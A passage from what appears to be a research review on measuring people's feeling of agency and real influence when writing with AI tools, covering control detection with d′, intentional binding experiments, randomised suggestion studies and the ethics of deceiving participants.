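Another option is to have a stand-in play the user and respond to the new replies, as Kim and colleagues did with language models in their simulations. The result then depends on how well the stand-in imitates the real user. Testing every possible conversation is impractical, because 20 versions of each reply in a five-turn conversation would produce 20⁵, or 3.2 million, conversations.

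A researcher can also run the experiment on people as they work, by having the tool ignore a randomly chosen message. The users' later messages are then real reactions to what they saw. But a user who notices that the tool ignored her message will probably repeat it, and the final essay may come out much the same. The message would then seem to have had no influence on the essay, even though the user had enough influence to make up for its loss. Because this design measures the effect of one message, it can easily understate the user's influence over the whole conversation.

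### Telling real control from sham control

Researchers can ask people to tell real control from sham control instead of asking how much control they feel. In a control detection task, a person's input works on some trials and not on others, and after each trial the person says whether they were in control. A "yes" counts as a hit if the input worked and as a false alarm if it didn't.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for problems such as spotting a faint tone in noise, combines the two rates into a measure called d′ ("d prime"):

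d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of zero means the person can't tell real trials from sham ones.

Suppose someone says "in control" on 80% of real trials and 70% of sham trials. Her d′ is 0.84 − 0.52, or about 0.32. This is low despite her high hit rate, because she says "in control" on most trials of both kinds. Someone more cautious may have far fewer hits but be much better at telling real trials from sham ones.

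| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Correct answers, if half the trials are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Usually says "in control"** | 80% | 70% | 0.32 | 55% |
| **Rarely says "in control"** | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 70% |

A study that included only real trials would rank these two people the wrong way round.

In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, 48 people tried to move a cursor that followed either their action or a path from an earlier trial. They said they were in control on 88% of trials where the cursor followed their action and 36% of trials where it didn't. Their sensitivity to the difference (d′), calculated for each person and then averaged, was 1.24. They could therefore tell the two kinds of trial apart fairly well, but they leaned towards reporting control on both.

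This habit is usually sensible, like the typists' assumption that they had typed whatever was on the screen. It causes trouble only where sham control is common.

Researchers can also vary control by degrees. In *Perception and control*, a dot started, stopped and changed speed with the participant's mouse, but its direction mixed her movement with a recording. At 80% control, her movement made up 80% of the mixture. Participants then tried to detect whether their control had changed. *New measures of agency from an adaptive sensorimotor task* reports that this kind of task can reliably estimate, in fewer than 100 trials, how much control a person needs before noticing it.

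Nobody seems to have used the method much with text, and the results would need careful interpretation. A tool could follow a user's instruction about the thesis in half the trials and ignore it in the rest, and she could say which had happened. With the essays about working from home, if she said "in control" whenever the essay argued her thesis, she would be right on 75% of the trials where the tool followed her instruction and wrong on 65% of those where it ignored it, for a d′ of about 0.29. Even someone with perfect judgement couldn't do better going by the thesis alone, because the instruction changed so little. Researchers who want to test judgement should therefore include instructions that reruns have shown to change the output a lot.

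### Intentional binding

All of these tests except the rerun depend on people's answers about control, choice or credit. Researchers can look for the feeling of agency without asking about it by measuring intentional binding, the felt shortening of the time between a voluntary action and its effect. They have people read the position of a fast-moving clock hand or estimate the interval in milliseconds, and usually treat greater shortening as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency.

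In *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research*, Coyle (2013) describes two early uses of the method on computer interfaces. In the first, people caused a beep either by pressing a key or by tapping their own arm, which had a sensor on it. The beep always came 250 milliseconds later, but the delay felt like about 207 milliseconds after a key press and about 141 after a tap. Coyle takes the shorter perceived delay as a sign that people feel more control with a tap. Their influence was the same in both cases, because both actions caused the beep every time.

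In the second experiment, first published in 2012, 24 participants pointed at targets with a mouse. The program helped by pulling the pointer towards the targets, at one of four strengths from none to very obvious. Hitting a target caused a beep after a varying delay, and participants estimated how long the delay was. With no help or mild help, their estimates were about 16 or 17 milliseconds too short on average. With medium and high help, they were about 10 and 5 milliseconds too long. Only the step from mild to medium help made a significant difference.

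Coyle suggests that there may be a tipping point up to which a computer can help without weakening the feeling of agency. The evidence is a 26-millisecond shift in a small group's estimates of the time between hitting a target and hearing a beep. The study tested only one method of helping, and the help had ended by the time participants hit the target. We can infer little from this result about tools that write whole documents.

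Two experiments described in the review by Limerick and colleagues show why binding can't measure influence. In one, by Moore and Haggard, people who strongly expected their action to have an effect showed binding even on trials where nothing followed. In the other, by Obhi and Hall, people working with a computer partner showed no binding even when they knew they had caused the tone themselves.

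It also suits very short events. According to the same review, binding for a simple key press breaks down beyond about 650 milliseconds, although the flight simulator study found it at 2,250 milliseconds. A user who spends two minutes on a request and waits 30 seconds for the essay is well outside that range.

### Commanding a computer

The ghost game, in which a player's key press made a computer announce a direction, was the second of two experiments by Didion and colleagues. The first, with 35 people in the analysis, used a less interesting task in which a key press caused a beep, a synthetic voice then said a direction, and a square moved that way. People perceived the gap between key press and beep as shorter than it was, and the gap between voice and movement as longer. Whether they had chosen the direction made no difference.

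The ghost game dropped the beep and added points to win or lose. The 47 people in the analysis underestimated the gap between the key press and the voice by about 42 milliseconds on average (p = .006). They overestimated the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement by about 31 milliseconds, which wasn't significant (p = .059). These figures are the basis for the claim that players had an immediate feeling of agency over the computer's response but not over the final outcome.

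The averages aren't raw errors, because the researchers first used a regression to remove the effect of the interval's true length. If it was an ordinary regression, the remaining errors average zero over all the trials, so a negative average for one gap almost automatically comes with a positive average for the other. It is therefore safer to conclude that the first gap felt shorter relative to the second, rather than that players had no feeling of agency over the ghost at all. The researchers report that the raw errors showed a similar pattern in the first experiment.

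Didion and colleagues also say that people judged themselves the cause when the outcome was meaningful and their command was specific. The evidence that specificity matters is good. Players who pressed the spacebar denied causing the movement even when it won them points, so success doesn't explain the difference. But the researchers didn't vary how meaningful the outcome was within the game or ask for judgements in the duller first experiment. And since players who could choose tried for the points 99% of the time, the game can't show whether they would have judged themselves the cause of a loss.

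### What binding measures

Experiments conflict on whether binding reflects agency or just any perceived cause and effect. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, a 2019 study by Suzuki and colleagues, used virtual reality to compare people who pressed a button with people who watched a virtual hand press it. Binding was equally strong in both cases, which suggests that it doesn't require agency.

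Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, failed to replicate this result. They suspected that mixing short and long intervals had drawn everyone's estimates towards the middle and hidden a difference, so they presented each length in its own block. Their 26 participants' estimates of the interval averaged 271 milliseconds when they pressed the button and 335 when they watched the hand. In a second experiment, they mixed the intervals again and still found stronger binding for real presses, so mixing may not explain the original result.

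Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*. They compared voluntary movements with movements that an outside force produced and found that time estimates were no shorter for the voluntary ones. Both kinds of movement led to shorter estimates than an external signal did, so the body's movement may matter more than the intention to move.

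Binding doesn't agree well with people's own reports either. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, a virtual reality study, found that stronger binding went with higher ratings of agency in only one of six conditions, when people acted themselves and the effect followed within 200 milliseconds. Binding may measure the feeling of agency while ratings measure the judgement, as its defenders would say, but it could equally measure something else. Until researchers settle that, a binding result is at most a clue to the feeling. Even a large effect would not be evidence of influence.

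### Testing the tool's influence on the person

To find out whether a tool changed what people wrote, a researcher has to vary its suggestions at random, as Jakesch and colleagues did.

Logs and interviews can't replace that comparison. One writer interviewed by Bhat and colleagues disagreed with the assistant but accepted a few suggestions, explaining that they were "thinking about how I would delete it". The log shows that the writer accepted suggestions and the interview shows that they felt in charge, but neither shows what the writer would have written without the assistant.

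### Deceiving participants

Sham controls, hidden help, swapped choices and false verdicts all involve deception, and asking permission for the exact trick would spoil the test. Researchers usually get consent for a study that may withhold some information, explain everything afterwards, and then let people withdraw their data. The stakes should also be low. A false verdict should be about a practice paragraph rather than someone's performance at her job, and a secretly altered text shouldn't leave the laboratory under a participant's name.

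Researchers can avoid some of the deception. In a control detection task, they can tell people at the start that their input won't always work, because the task is to judge whether it does. Rerunning a conversation deceives nobody, but the researcher still needs permission to use it, since it may be private.

Companies that put sham controls in real products have a weaker excuse than researchers, because their users haven't agreed to an experiment and aren't told about the deception afterwards. Hsu and colleagues found only a small placebo effect, which they count as a further objection to using such controls on social media. If a fake setting hardly makes people feel better, it has little benefit to justify deceiving them.

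### Matching the test to the gap

A measure that detects one kind of gap well can miss another completely. For each gap, the table lists a test that would reveal it and a measure that someone might use by mistake.

| Gap | A measure that detects it | A measure that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Illusory control:** a user thinks her input mattered more than it did | Her prediction of the results with and without the input, compared with reruns | A control rating alone |
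| **Unnoticed alteration:** someone accepts a changed choice or text as her own | Covert substitution, with unaltered items for comparison and questions afterwards | Her approval of the final version |
| **Unnoticed influence:** suggestions change what she writes or thinks without her realising | Random assignment to different suggestions or none, compared with what people say influenced them | A count of accepted words |
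| **Self-serving credit:** she claims more after success than after failure | Random verdicts on finished work | Claims about failures only |
| **Source error:** she forgets who supplied an idea | A later memory test, checked against the log | A test of whether she remembers the idea |
| **Misjudged share:** she states a larger or smaller share than she contributed | Her estimate and the logged share, in the same unit | The correlation between estimates and logged shares |
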